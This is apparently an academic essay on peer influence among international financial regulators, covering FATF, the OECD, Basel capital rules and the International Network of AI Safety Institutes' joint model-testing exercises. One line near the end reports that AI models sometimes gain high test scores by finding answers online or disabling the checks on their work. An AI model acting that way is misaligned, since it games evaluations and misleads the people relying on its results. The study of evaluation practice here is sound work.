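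The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, has added more checks. Its current procedures (2022), last amended in June 2026, apply to a new round of what it calls mutual evaluations. The original text (FATF, 2022) lists "sufficient peer pressure and accountability" among the aims of follow-up. It also requires reports to be consistent with one another in their findings and ratings, so that a country cannot get a better rating just because its reviewers were more lenient.

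An evaluation asks whether a country has the required laws and, separately, whether they work. The assessment team writes two drafts after its visit. Other reviewers then check the report's quality and consistency, and the team meets the country's officials face to face to settle what they can. The remaining disputes go to the plenary, where delegates decide whether to adopt the report. NUP (2026) describes these delegates as negotiating changes and challenging findings. The process allows for another quality check after the plenary. After adoption, the country's minister also receives a notice, so the criticism reaches beyond the delegates.

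These checks reduce the room for favours, but they also move decisions away from the debate in which a delegate's colleagues judge her. An official may find it easier to dismiss a consistency check by people she has never met than a question from somebody she respects. The two kinds of scrutiny may work best together. *Beyond Pledge and Review*, by Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, reviews research on similar mechanisms for human rights, trade, labour and monetary policy. It associates better performance with features including a combination of expert and peer review, and repeated contact between participants.

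FATF also now reviews countries more often, on a six-year cycle instead of the ten years that earlier rounds took on average, according to its page on the FATF methodology (2022). More of the officials who promised a reform should therefore still be in their jobs when colleagues ask about it. At a joint meeting in June 2025, delegates approved the new round's first evaluation, of Latvia, by the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body Moneyval (FATF 2025). Reports on Belgium and Malaysia, the first FATF members to go through the new procedure, followed in October (FATF 2025). It is too early to know whether the extra checks have made reports stricter or changed what governments do.

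### The blacklist and the opinion of colleagues

A poor FATF evaluation can put a country on a public list of those with serious weaknesses, while a poor OECD one usually has no such consequence. For the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, FATF asks governments to make their banks restrict or stop business with the country. Other listed countries go on a "grey list" while they carry out promised reforms. An official who wants a good report may be thinking of her country's banks, her colleagues' respect or both.

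FATF's members at first rejected blacklists and relied on evaluations and peer pressure. They began to use lists only in 2000, eleven years after its founding. They evidently did not think the opinion of colleagues would persuade everyone.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman interviewed officials in developing countries about why they had adopted these rules, and in 2008 he reported mixed motives. Some governments acted under the direct threat of a blacklist. Some copied the rules because respectable modern states had them, whether or not they suited a small economy with little money laundering. Others feared losing business to financial centres that had already complied. The first and third motives are material inducements. The second is close to acculturation, although the audience may have been investors and foreign governments at least as much as fellow regulators. An official could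 easily have all three motives and not know which was decisive.

Researchers disagree about whether the lists do any damage. One statistical analysis found that listed countries did not have significantly lower cross-border bank liabilities, share and bond purchases, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks may pay little attention to the lists because they have dozens of others to check, and because specialist companies sell them much more detailed information about individual clients. Another analysis compared listed countries with weighted combinations of similar unlisted ones and found economic losses.

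Even if the lists turn out to be harmless, this would not prove that officials comply out of concern for their standing. A finance minister who wrongly believes that investors will leave is still responding to an expected material loss. Separating the two motives would require knowing what officials believed at the time, or studying reviews that don't involve a blacklist.

The OECD group and GRECO come closer to that. Their delegates feel pressure even though nobody routinely tells banks to avoid their countries, so a review can make officials uncomfortable without a blacklist. But the OECD group's best-known success, the United Kingdom's Bribery Act of 2010, came after the group had threatened to blacklist British companies and a bribery scandal had put the government under pressure at home. Elsewhere the group's results are modest. By about 2020, 21 of its 44 members had never concluded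 a foreign bribery case, and the campaign group Transparency International counted only four that enforced the convention actively, down from seven in 2018.

### The Basel Committee's grades

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run a narrower review, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which compares members' bank rules with the Basel standards. Experts from other members go through the national rules, discuss gaps with the country's supervisors and judge how much each gap matters. The Committee then publishes one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

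Grades make countries easier to compare than lists of recommendations do. A bribery report may criticise every country it covers, so a delegate can claim that hers did about as well as the rest, which she couldn't do if her country were graded "materially non-compliant" and others "compliant". As Bernheim's theory would suggest, a boundary between two grades gives supervisors a reason to close even small gaps.

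Members can get credit for changing their rules while an assessment is under way, and many have done so. When a supervisor has left a rule alone for years and then amends it between the assessors' questions and the published grade, the review very probably caused the change. The statistics on Basel II could not support as strong a conclusion about cause.

It is unclear from the amendments why supervisors made them. They may have been responding to investors and foreign regulators, who can read the grade just as colleagues can. Some may have learned from the assessors that they had misread a standard, which would be persuasion or correction. Supervisors are also most likely to make the changes that cost their banks least, such as fixing a definition, so the number of amendments is a poor measure of how much the review changed the banks' capital.

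The programme's grades also concern the text of the rules, so a country can get a good Basel grade for rules that its supervisors enforce weakly. The OECD group, by contrast, checks whether prosecutors have brought cases, and FATF checks whether a country's laws work in practice. A poor Basel grade carries no penalty, and a government that prefers its own rule can keep it.

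## Why peer influence often stops at the national border

In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades. Supervisors from EU countries had helped negotiate the standards and agreed to them in 2010. But the European Parliament and the member governments write EU banking law, and they changed several parts that European banks disliked most. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, quotes a British Treasury minister who said of the draft law in 2012, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement".

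Peer influence can work on an official exactly as Goodman and Jinks describe and still leave her country's rules almost unchanged.

### What regulators cannot promise one another

Verdier argues in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* that laws, legislators and other domestic constraints tie regulators to interests at home, so they cannot pursue a rule simply because it is best for the world. When a standard would help some countries and hurt others, regulators divide along national lines.

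Trade negotiators can often settle such a dispute with a swap, such as admitting more foreign beef in return for selling more cars. A bank supervisor has only bank rules to offer, so she cannot compensate a country that would lose from a standard. The network then either weakens the standard until nobody loses much, or adopts the version its most powerful members prefer. Once the standard is agreed, each regulator still faces pressure at home to bend it in favour of local firms. Verdier thought that networks could neither monitor nor punish this, so their standards would tend to break down. The Basel Committee has since dealt with part of the monitoring problem through its grades, but not with enforcement.

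He therefore expected networks to succeed where everyone gains from doing the same thing, and to struggle where interests diverge. He tested this on three networks.

- **Bank capital.** The 1988 Basel accord did raise capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually got looser versions of it from their national regulators, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it. Verdier thinks that banking interests essentially drove Basel II, which brought capital requirements closer to the banks' own methods of managing risk.
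- **Securities.** Regulators of developed markets cooperate well against fraud through IOSCO. Offshore financial centres are a different matter, because many of them attract business by regulating lightly and disclosing little. Efforts to make them cooperate involved a good deal of tension, and powerful countries used coercive measures through bodies such as the OECD and FATF.
- **Competition.** Authorities have reduced the delays and inconsistent procedures that arise when several countries review the same merger. Agreeing on whether to allow the merger is harder. In July 2001, three months before the International Competition Network began, the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had approved.

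This pattern is a problem for the theory of peer influence. If a common procedure saves everybody trouble, officials will follow it whether or not they care what their colleagues think. Their wish for respect should make the most visible difference when following a rule causes problems at home, but Verdier found networks weak in those cases. However, he did not measure peer pressure in his three cases, so some of the failures may have occurred because the members never agreed on a norm.

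Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, later extended the argument to five aims of financial cooperation. Regulators had largely succeeded in helping one another with supervision and enforcement, and in harmonising some rules to remove barriers to business. They had done badly at raising standards in countries with strong domestic resistance, at keeping capital requirements high together, and at stopping countries from making things worse by acting alone. When an international bank fails, for example, each country often grabs whatever assets it can reach for its own creditors.

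He found that initiatives usually succeeded if at least one of three groups (regulators, the financial industry and the governments of the great powers) strongly supported them and the other two tolerated them. He treats regulators as an interest group of their own. They value some cooperation, but they also want to keep their authority at home and dislike binding rules and international oversight. If supervisors share that preference, a close peer community could weaken international rules.

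Zaring defended the networks in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009). He thought Verdier was holding them to an unrealistic standard, since governments also break treaties, and grand bargains such as the Law of the Sea Convention have often stalled because so many countries belong to them. He also asked what was wrong with coordination, since people sign contracts because both sides expect to gain, and nobody considers a contract a failure for that reason. But he conceded that in the financial crisis then under way, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had taken charge instead of the networks. His argument is a good defence of networks but gives much less support to the idea of peer pressure, because in most of the successes he defends, the members wanted the same thing.

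### Regulators who need a foreign agreement

Domestic politics can also lead a regulator to seek international standards. In *Capital Rules* (2004), the political scientist David Singer tried to explain why some regulators campaign for such standards while others actively resist them. He used a principal-agent framework, in which politicians delegate a job to the regulator and may become dissatisfied with the regulator.

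Voters blame politicians when banks fail, and banks complain when strict rules cost them business. Politicians therefore want a bank regulator to keep their country's banks both stable and competitive, which is hard to do. In quiet times she can usually find a rule that satisfies both demands. After a banking crisis she may have to tighten it, and if foreign banks are under lighter rules, they will take business from her country's banks. She can avoid this by getting foreign regulators to tighten their rules too.

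The 1988 accord fits this explanation well. After the debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress passed a law in 1983 that told American regulators to strengthen banks' capital and to encourage other countries to do the same. Paul Volcker got the Basel Committee's mandate on capital the next year. He was doing what Congress had asked, though a delegate watching him might have seen an admired colleague arguing for a stricter professional norm, and Volcker may well have believed in that norm. In the model of the supervisor's choice, the domestic instruction d had changed, and a concern for standing isn't needed to explain why he followed it.

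On Singer's account, therefore, regulators' enthusiasm for an international standard is weak evidence of peer influence where their politicians wanted one. The Japanese, French and German supervisors are a better test because they at first opposed common capital rules. But even here peers may not explain the shift, because the central bank governors had pressed for agreement and these countries' banks wanted to do business in New York and London.

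### Agreement abroad and resistance at home

Quaglia combined the international and domestic levels of analysis. When regulators negotiate in Basel, politicians mostly leave them alone, and the lobbyists who follow the talks come from large international banks. Politicians first look closely at the agreement when regulators bring it home. Smaller banks that had no voice in Basel have easy access to their local representatives and can find allies among their business borrowers.

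She compared the last two Basel accords in the United States and the European Union, using documents and interviews with policymakers and industry representatives.

| Accord and jurisdiction | Main opponents at home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II, United States | Thousands of small banks outside its scope | Late, altered and not in practical use before the 2008 crisis |
| Basel II, European Union | No large group | EU law in June 2006 |
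| Basel III, United States | Small banks, which obtained some relief | Graded "largely compliant" |
| Basel III, European Union | Continental banks and their business borrowers | Graded "materially non-compliant" |

The American case is the most surprising, because the Federal Reserve had done more than anyone to start the Basel II project. Negotiations began in 1999, but Congress did not hold a hearing on them until February 2003. Regulators then decided to apply the accord to about a dozen large banks, which held roughly two-thirds of the country's bank assets, and to leave some 7,000 others under Basel I.

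In 2005 the regulators estimated that under the Basel accord required capital would fall by about 15 percent on average, and by more than 26 percent at half of the large banks. The small banks protested that their biggest competitors would get an unfair advantage. Almost every member of the House of Representatives has small banks in their district, while the big ones are concentrated in a few states. Members of both parties proposed a bill that would have made the agencies agree on a common position before they negotiated in Basel. The bill failed, but the agencies delayed their draft rule to September 2006 and added safeguards against large falls in capital. They issued the final rule in December 2007, after the accord's deadline.

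The Federal Reserve was keen to go ahead, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when a bank fails, worried about stability. Both agencies belong to the Basel Committee, so their officials had met the same foreign colleagues. As with the Chinese diplomats and army officers in Geneva, what their agency does at home predicts the officials' positions better than their contact with colleagues abroad does.

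The same accord caused little trouble in the European Union. A study for the European Commission predicted effects on banks' capital ranging from a 3 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. Many small European banks could also use a simple version of the internal models that American regulators reserved for the largest banks. Nobody organised to stop the accord because no large group stood to lose from it.

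Basel III reversed the positions. Many banks in continental Europe relied on hybrids, securities with features of both debt and shares, which no longer counted as capital under the new accord. The accord also stopped groups that combine banking and insurance from counting the same capital twice, and it gave no special treatment to loans to small businesses. European supervisors in Basel had not been receptive to their own banks' complaints about some of these rules, such as the one on small-business loans.

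This is some of the better evidence that regulators in a network will depart from the interests of their home industry. But it came just after a financial crisis, when banks had less influence and supervisors had their own good reasons to want them to hold more capital.

The banks then took the same complaints to Brussels and the national capitals. The European Banking Federation issued a joint statement with the employers' association Business Europe. Associations of small firms warned that credit would dry up. The resulting EU law of 2013 allowed some hybrids and the double counting of insurance capital, and lowered the capital banks needed for loans to small businesses.

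American regulators avoided this outcome by giving way early to the groups most likely to block the rules. They received more than 2,000 comments on their Basel III proposal, a petition from people at nearly 4,200 small banks, and a letter from more than fifty senators. The final rule eased several requirements for small banks and kept the toughest ones for large banks.

The evidence covers only four cases, and the measure of compliance counts stricter rules as departures. The American rule was stricter than Basel II in some respects, because it kept a separate limit on total borrowing and a temporary floor under capital. If the United States had followed its peers' agreement promptly and in full, its largest banks would have entered the 2008 crisis with less capital. Domestic resistance to a peer norm sometimes benefits the public, even if the people resisting mainly want to protect their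 own business.

Such resistance needs organised opponents who know which rules are planned. In many developing countries, few people outside the central bank follow capital rules. That may be one reason why *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, a version of Jones and Zeitz's study, found that professional ties mattered in developing countries.

### How discretion limits the effect

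The earlier model gave the rule x that a supervisor would choose, on a scale from 0 (a minimum of 8 percent) to 10 (10 percent), and assumed that his choice became national policy. Let δ (delta) be the share of the decision that falls within his delegated discretion, from 0 to 1, and let g be the position of everyone else who has a say. Policy y is then a weighted average:

y = δx + (1 − δ)g

If the others hold their part at 0, the second term is zero and the change in policy is y = δx. A supervisor who cares strongly about standing chose x = 4.6. With δ = 0.25, policy moves by only about 1.1, which raises the capital minimum from 8 to 8.2 percent.

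The table compares him with a supervisor who has the same private view but does not care what his peers think, and so chooses 0.5.

| Share he decides (δ) | Minimum with strong concern for standing | Minimum with none | Effect of standing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.91% | 8.10% | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 8.46% | 8.05% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 8.23% | 8.03% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 8.00% | 8.00% | 0 |

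These numbers are also invented, but they show why a large change in an official can have little visible effect on her country's laws. A researcher who looked only at the law in the third row would find a difference of 0.2 percentage points and would probably conclude that the meetings had no effect on anyone.

The others may also react. If legislators resent what the supervisor agreed abroad, they can push their part of the decision below 0. With δ = 0.25, they would cancel his whole effect by moving to about −1.5, a minimum of 7.7 percent. A stronger reaction could make the rule weaker than it would have been without peer pressure. The others may instead move up, for example when a minister reads a critical review and gives the supervisor the law he wanted.

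The model measures discretion in two ways. The weight a is how much the supervisor minds departing from his instructions when he makes his own choice, and the share δ is how much of the outcome he decides. An official whose δ is close to 0 may find it easy to promise a lot abroad, because everyone at home knows that the promise does not bind them.

Formal powers are a poor guide to δ. Judged by those powers, American regulators should have a larger share than European ones, because American agencies issue the rules that carry out Basel accords, whereas in the European Union the Parliament and the Council have to pass a law. Yet hearings, letters and the threat of a bill were enough to delay Basel II for years. The share also changes over time. It seems close to 1 during the talks in Basel, when hardly any politician pays attention, and falls when the costs become clear. A supervisor may therefore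 make a promise in good faith and later find that she had less authority than she thought.

### Can a state want respect?

A sceptic may object that a country has no feelings, so a theory about embarrassment cannot explain what countries do.

Goodman and Jinks answered that states can conform without having feelings. They drew on organisational sociology, which studies, among other things, why organisations come to look alike. A new university sets up departments, degrees and a graduation ceremony because universities have them. Its founders may never ask whether each is useful, but applicants and donors would be suspicious of a university without them. On this view, states are organisations too. A newly independent country founds a central bank and an environment ministry because proper states have them, and the lawyers and civil servants who draft the plans already have that model in mind.

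Alvarez objected that this account left out most of what decides such matters inside a government. He pointed to the rivalry between the two British ministries over the Genocide Convention, a few stubborn individuals, and lawyers with specific objections. He added that policymakers are unlikely to rely on a process that may take more than twenty years. The officials shifted only after a new Labour government changed the policy.

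The British files also show influence stopping inside the government. In a 1955 minute quoted by Goodman and Jinks, the Foreign Office wrote that it would have recommended joining long ago but had met "solid obstruction of the kind that only the Home Office can produce". The Home Office controlled enough of the decision to block ratification.

The Foreign Office was also partly to blame. The Home Office was prepared to ratify with a reservation to protect political asylum, meaning a formal statement that Britain would not accept one part of the treaty. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, strongly opposed this, and his department held that reservations to the core of a treaty were morally wrong and legally invalid. So the people who most wanted Britain to join rejected the compromise that would probably have allowed it. If Fitzmaurice was following the standards of his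 fellow international lawyers, then a professional norm delayed the ratification that other foreign opinion was demanding.

Goodman and Jinks replied that it still makes sense to study states, even if only people are socialized, because states, like other complex organisations, pursue purposes and have legal rights and duties. They also thought case studies can hide a pattern. A researcher who followed a hundred countries as they wrote their constitutions would find a hundred different stories about parties and personalities, yet the constitutions have become more and more alike. Britain was also an unusual test, because it had always accepted that genocide was wrong and was arguing only about the treaty.

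The reply explains why each country's politics alone cannot account for the resemblance between states, but not which officials have to change before a policy does. For bank capital, at least, one can answer that question fairly definitely in each country by listing the agencies, ministers and legislators who share in the decision. Few of these people have foreign colleagues whose respect they would mind losing.

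### Adopted on paper

Governments can adopt treaties and bank rules without acting on them, and Alvarez focused his criticism on this gap. A few people can decide to sign a treaty against torture, but preventing torture means retraining the police, setting up independent ombudsmen and finding the money. He thought Goodman and Jinks could explain why a government signs but had not said when it goes on to do the rest.

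Quaglia distinguishes three kinds of compliance with a financial standard: governments adopting rules that give it legal effect, supervisors enforcing those rules, and banks behaving as the standard requires. Her findings concern only the first. She cites a 2006 study by Hyoung-Kyu Chey, with "cosmetic compliance" in its title, of how Japan applied the Basel accord between 1998 and 2003.

Each of these steps has its own δ because different people control each one. The published rule is the easiest step for foreign colleagues to see, so their opinion influences it most, though it may matter least. If a country moves its rule by 1.1 on the earlier scale and its supervisors enforce half of the change, practice moves by 0.55.

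Studies that count adopted rules can also miss peer influence. In many countries, supervisors can confidentially require an individual bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum. A supervisor who cannot change the statute could still apply her peers' 10 percent, bank by bank, if she had come to see it as part of doing the job properly, and none of these studies would detect it. Such requirements may be the most promising place to look for peer influence in banking, but their confidentiality makes them among the hardest to study.

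### American regulators under Trump

Donald Trump's first term was a useful test of peer influence, because regulators' domestic principals changed sharply while their foreign peers stayed much the same. His administration withdrew from many international commitments. If regulators only did what their principals wanted, financial cooperation should have suffered too.

International cooperation on financial regulation largely survived under Trump. Zaring, in *The Globalized Governance of Finance*, reports that Jerome Powell, Trump's choice to chair the Federal Reserve, called international regulatory cooperation "essential". Randal Quarles, Trump's appointee as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, campaigned successfully to become chair of the Financial Stability Board. The Treasury said it generally supported finishing the remaining Basel reforms, and the Basel Committee completed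 them in December 2017.

Zaring calls this kind of cooperation "sticky". He suggests that it may have convinced even officials who favour lighter regulation, or that global finance left them no choice but to take part. Only the first explanation could be peer influence. The regulators also had the Treasury's support, so they were not defying their principals. The White House may have cared much less about bank capital than about trade, which left regulators with a large δ.

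It was also easier to attend meetings and express support than to implement the agreement. The United States still had to write the 2017 agreement into its own rules, and its regulators did not publish a proposal until 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the proposal would have raised capital requirements at the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent, and a 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9 percent for the largest ones.

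In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed new rules (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). They would lower capital requirements by about 5 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out that the proposal set no deadline (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post, told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

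The estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the Basel text stayed the same between 2023 and 2026, while the American version went from a large increase in required capital to a small cut. The changes that can explain this were domestic: a campaign by the banks, an election and new people at the agencies. The regulators' wish to finish the Basel work may have helped keep the American version from being dropped, but it evidently did not determine how strict that version would be.

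The American delay then led others to delay. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its rules by a year, to January 2027, while it waited for American plans to become clearer. The European Union had applied most of the package from January 2025, but it twice postponed the part on trading risks because it feared its banks would be at a disadvantage. These decisions look more like competition than a loss of respect. They also fit Asch's finding that open dissent weakens conformity.

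The Federal Reserve withdrew completely from another network, the Network for Greening the Financial System, on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. Central banks and supervisors use the network to work on climate risks, and the Federal Reserve had joined in December 2020. It said the group's work had broadened into matters outside the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. It had both joined and left within weeks of a presidential election. Officials apparently adjusted to the incoming political leadership before anyone ordered them to, and the more than one hundred foreign institutions that remained members could not keep them from leaving. But Powell may also have thought leaving was right, since he had long said that the Federal Reserve should not make climate policy. Leaving did little harm to his relations with peers on other subjects, because the Federal Reserve kept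 its seat in Basel.

A year later, on 11 January 2026, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called the threat a pretext for pressure on interest rates. Two days later the heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and several other central banks declared their "full solidarity" with him.

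Few public documents show a peer community so clearly, since the signatories had little to gain and risked annoying the US government. But only American prosecutors and their superiors could continue or drop the investigation, and they did not belong to that community. Anna Breman had been governor of New Zealand's central bank for about six weeks when she signed, and the country's foreign minister, Winston Peters, soon told her publicly to stick to domestic monetary policy.

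## Are staff of AI institutes becoming a peer community?

Several of the central banks whose heads declared solidarity with Powell had been sending people to Basel since the 1970s. The government institutes that test advanced AI models have had an international network only since November 2024. Since then, their staff have tested models together three times and written some common guidance on how to do it. They published this work in unusual detail, including the names of the people involved, so outsiders can check whether the staff meet several of the conditions for a peer community.

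### Ten members and a new name

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement and were potential members. In September, however, the US government confirmed that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November with institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), they called themselves technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The same ten were still members in July 2026.

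Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the network had no formal way to choose members or make decisions. They suggested giving votes only to countries with an established institute and letting others take part in working groups. In practice, governments settled the membership among themselves, so belonging to the network is weak evidence of the skill of an institute's testers. The meetings are also open to outsiders. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the first as a technical working meeting that included experts from industry, universities and civil society.

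After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributes the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a wider trend. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still cooperate on measuring it, but a network devoted to measurement gives its members fewer grounds for criticising a colleague's government.

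### Three teams test one model

The first joint exercise was in October and November 2024, just before the launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same sets of questions, and their experts met weekly to discuss the tests. The table shows the model's scores out of 100 at each institute, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

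| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths problems, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap on the maths problems was surprising because the teams had used much the same method. They exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. Singapore then corrected its score.

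This was much closer to persuasion than to acculturation, because Singapore's team had a reason to change its figure that did not depend on what anyone thought of them. But Singapore's code may have been checked most closely because its figure differed from the other two. If all three teams had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

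The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Neither approach was a mistake, because a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should try hard to get it to perform well, while one who wants to know what ordinary users will see perhaps should not. The teams kept their different scores and discussed the trade-offs. On questions like this, which have no single right answer, a professional standard could change what testers do.

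The exercise shows that the staff share a technical language. The testers could read one another's code, and within weeks they found a fault that had lowered a score by six points. By comparison, a bank supervisor might spend months trying to learn how a foreign colleague counts capital in practice.

### Leaders and contributors

The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. It also wrote the guide the other institutes followed when judging the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity.

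The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the part on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, not including the United States. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in all three exercises for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and also found that the United States did not take part in this one. However, the hacking tests used software that the American institute had written.

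The members wanted to improve their methods more than to rate particular models, and they found several problems. In the fraud and leakage tests, other AI models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. These AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language and the judge. The humans also disagreed with one another. In ambiguous cases, such as an agent sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, some annotators insisted on a verdict, while others preferred to mark the case as impossible to assess.

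Members criticised the shared method openly. The French team objected that the instructions made the AI judge work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It wrote its own instructions and tried them on a different model. After feedback from the second exercise, the Singaporean team kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human annotators filled in. This was a sensible precaution, because the verdicts might have swayed the annotators, much as the majority swayed people in Asch's experiments.

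The checking missed an error in the report on agents. In one passage, the success rate of model E falls as testers make its output more random, while model F is unaffected. In the list of key findings, the two models are swapped. Nine institutes put their names to the report, so joint authorship does not guarantee that colleagues read one another's work closely.

The members also shared the work unequally. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Singapore and the UK led in all three. Kenya moved from annotating answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, running a model in any exercise. The reports may leave out some work, and they do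 not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

Members who cannot run the tests have less professional standing because they cannot catch a mistake like the one in Singapore's maths score. Kenyan testers can earn respect for good tasks, and France was the only other member without a leading role to contribute new ones. But Singaporean and British colleagues have little reason to worry about what the Kenyan testers think of a result.

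### Guidance for other testers

At the San Diego meeting, members compared views on how to test well. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They left five questions open, including how much testers should publish and whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

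They turned part of this into a best practice document, which they completed around the time of their meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that software or another AI model grades automatically. Much of its advice is concrete:

- Testers should separate the questions they use to refine their instructions from those they use for the final score. With 100 questions, they might use 4 for a first look, 72 to try out different instructions and settings, and the other 24 only for the reported result. Otherwise the score partly reflects practice on the same questions.
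- They should always grade answers in the same way when they compare models. Whether they should also give every model the same instructions depends on the purpose of the test.
- If an AI model does the grading, they should check a sample of its grades against human judgement.
- They should run several trials of each question, keep full records and read some of the transcripts. Models sometimes get a high score by finding the answers online or disabling the checks on their work.

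Several of these points come from problems in the joint exercises. The advice on instructions addresses the 2024 disagreement over reading comprehension. In 2025 the members based their language and fraud results on single runs, which they listed as a weakness, and in 2026 they advised others to run several trials. One would expect a professional standard to develop this way, as practitioners learn from their own mistakes.

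The standard is also specific enough that a colleague could notice if someone broke it, so it could serve as a peer norm. Its force is limited, however, because it is addressed to independent organisations that test models, and the members have not promised to follow it themselves or to check one another. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow it fully and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

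The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of the US standards agency NIST, had a large influence on the content of the best practice document, which refers readers to a NIST draft at almost every step. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and writes that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including that draft. In its account of its international work, CAISI also mentions aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This resembles what Raustiala called regulatory export. CAISI missed the third joint exercise but still supplied much of the text that the other members adopted. They may have adopted it because it was good, because it was ready, or because they wanted to keep the Americans involved.

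The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that three institutes wrote on questions the February list had left open. Singapore's paper discusses how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service assistant, not just the model inside it. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible about methods while withholding details that would help people misuse a model, for instance to build biological weapons. The French institute advises testers with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Writing such a paper lets colleagues come to regard an institute as the expert on its subject, and may be a better way to earn standing than annotating answers for somebody else's test.

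Research outside the institutes offers few settled standards for them to borrow. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Still, the institutes' habit of running the same test in several places seems unusual in their field.

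### Who keeps turning up

The members have met in person about as often as the Basel Committee does. After San Francisco, they met in Vancouver in July 2025, then in San Diego and Seoul. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) mentions the Vancouver meeting. They also planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. If they did, they have met five times in 20 months, or three times a year. But nobody has yet had time to attend nearly as many meetings as the longest-serving delegates of the early Basel Committee did.

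People who work on a joint test also deal with one another between meetings. The reports on languages and on agents both name their contributors, and the table shows how many people worked on both, along with the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded across the three exercises. They assigned names to institutes by the order in which they were listed, so the division by country is an estimate.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | People named in the language report | Of these, also named in the agents report |
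|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

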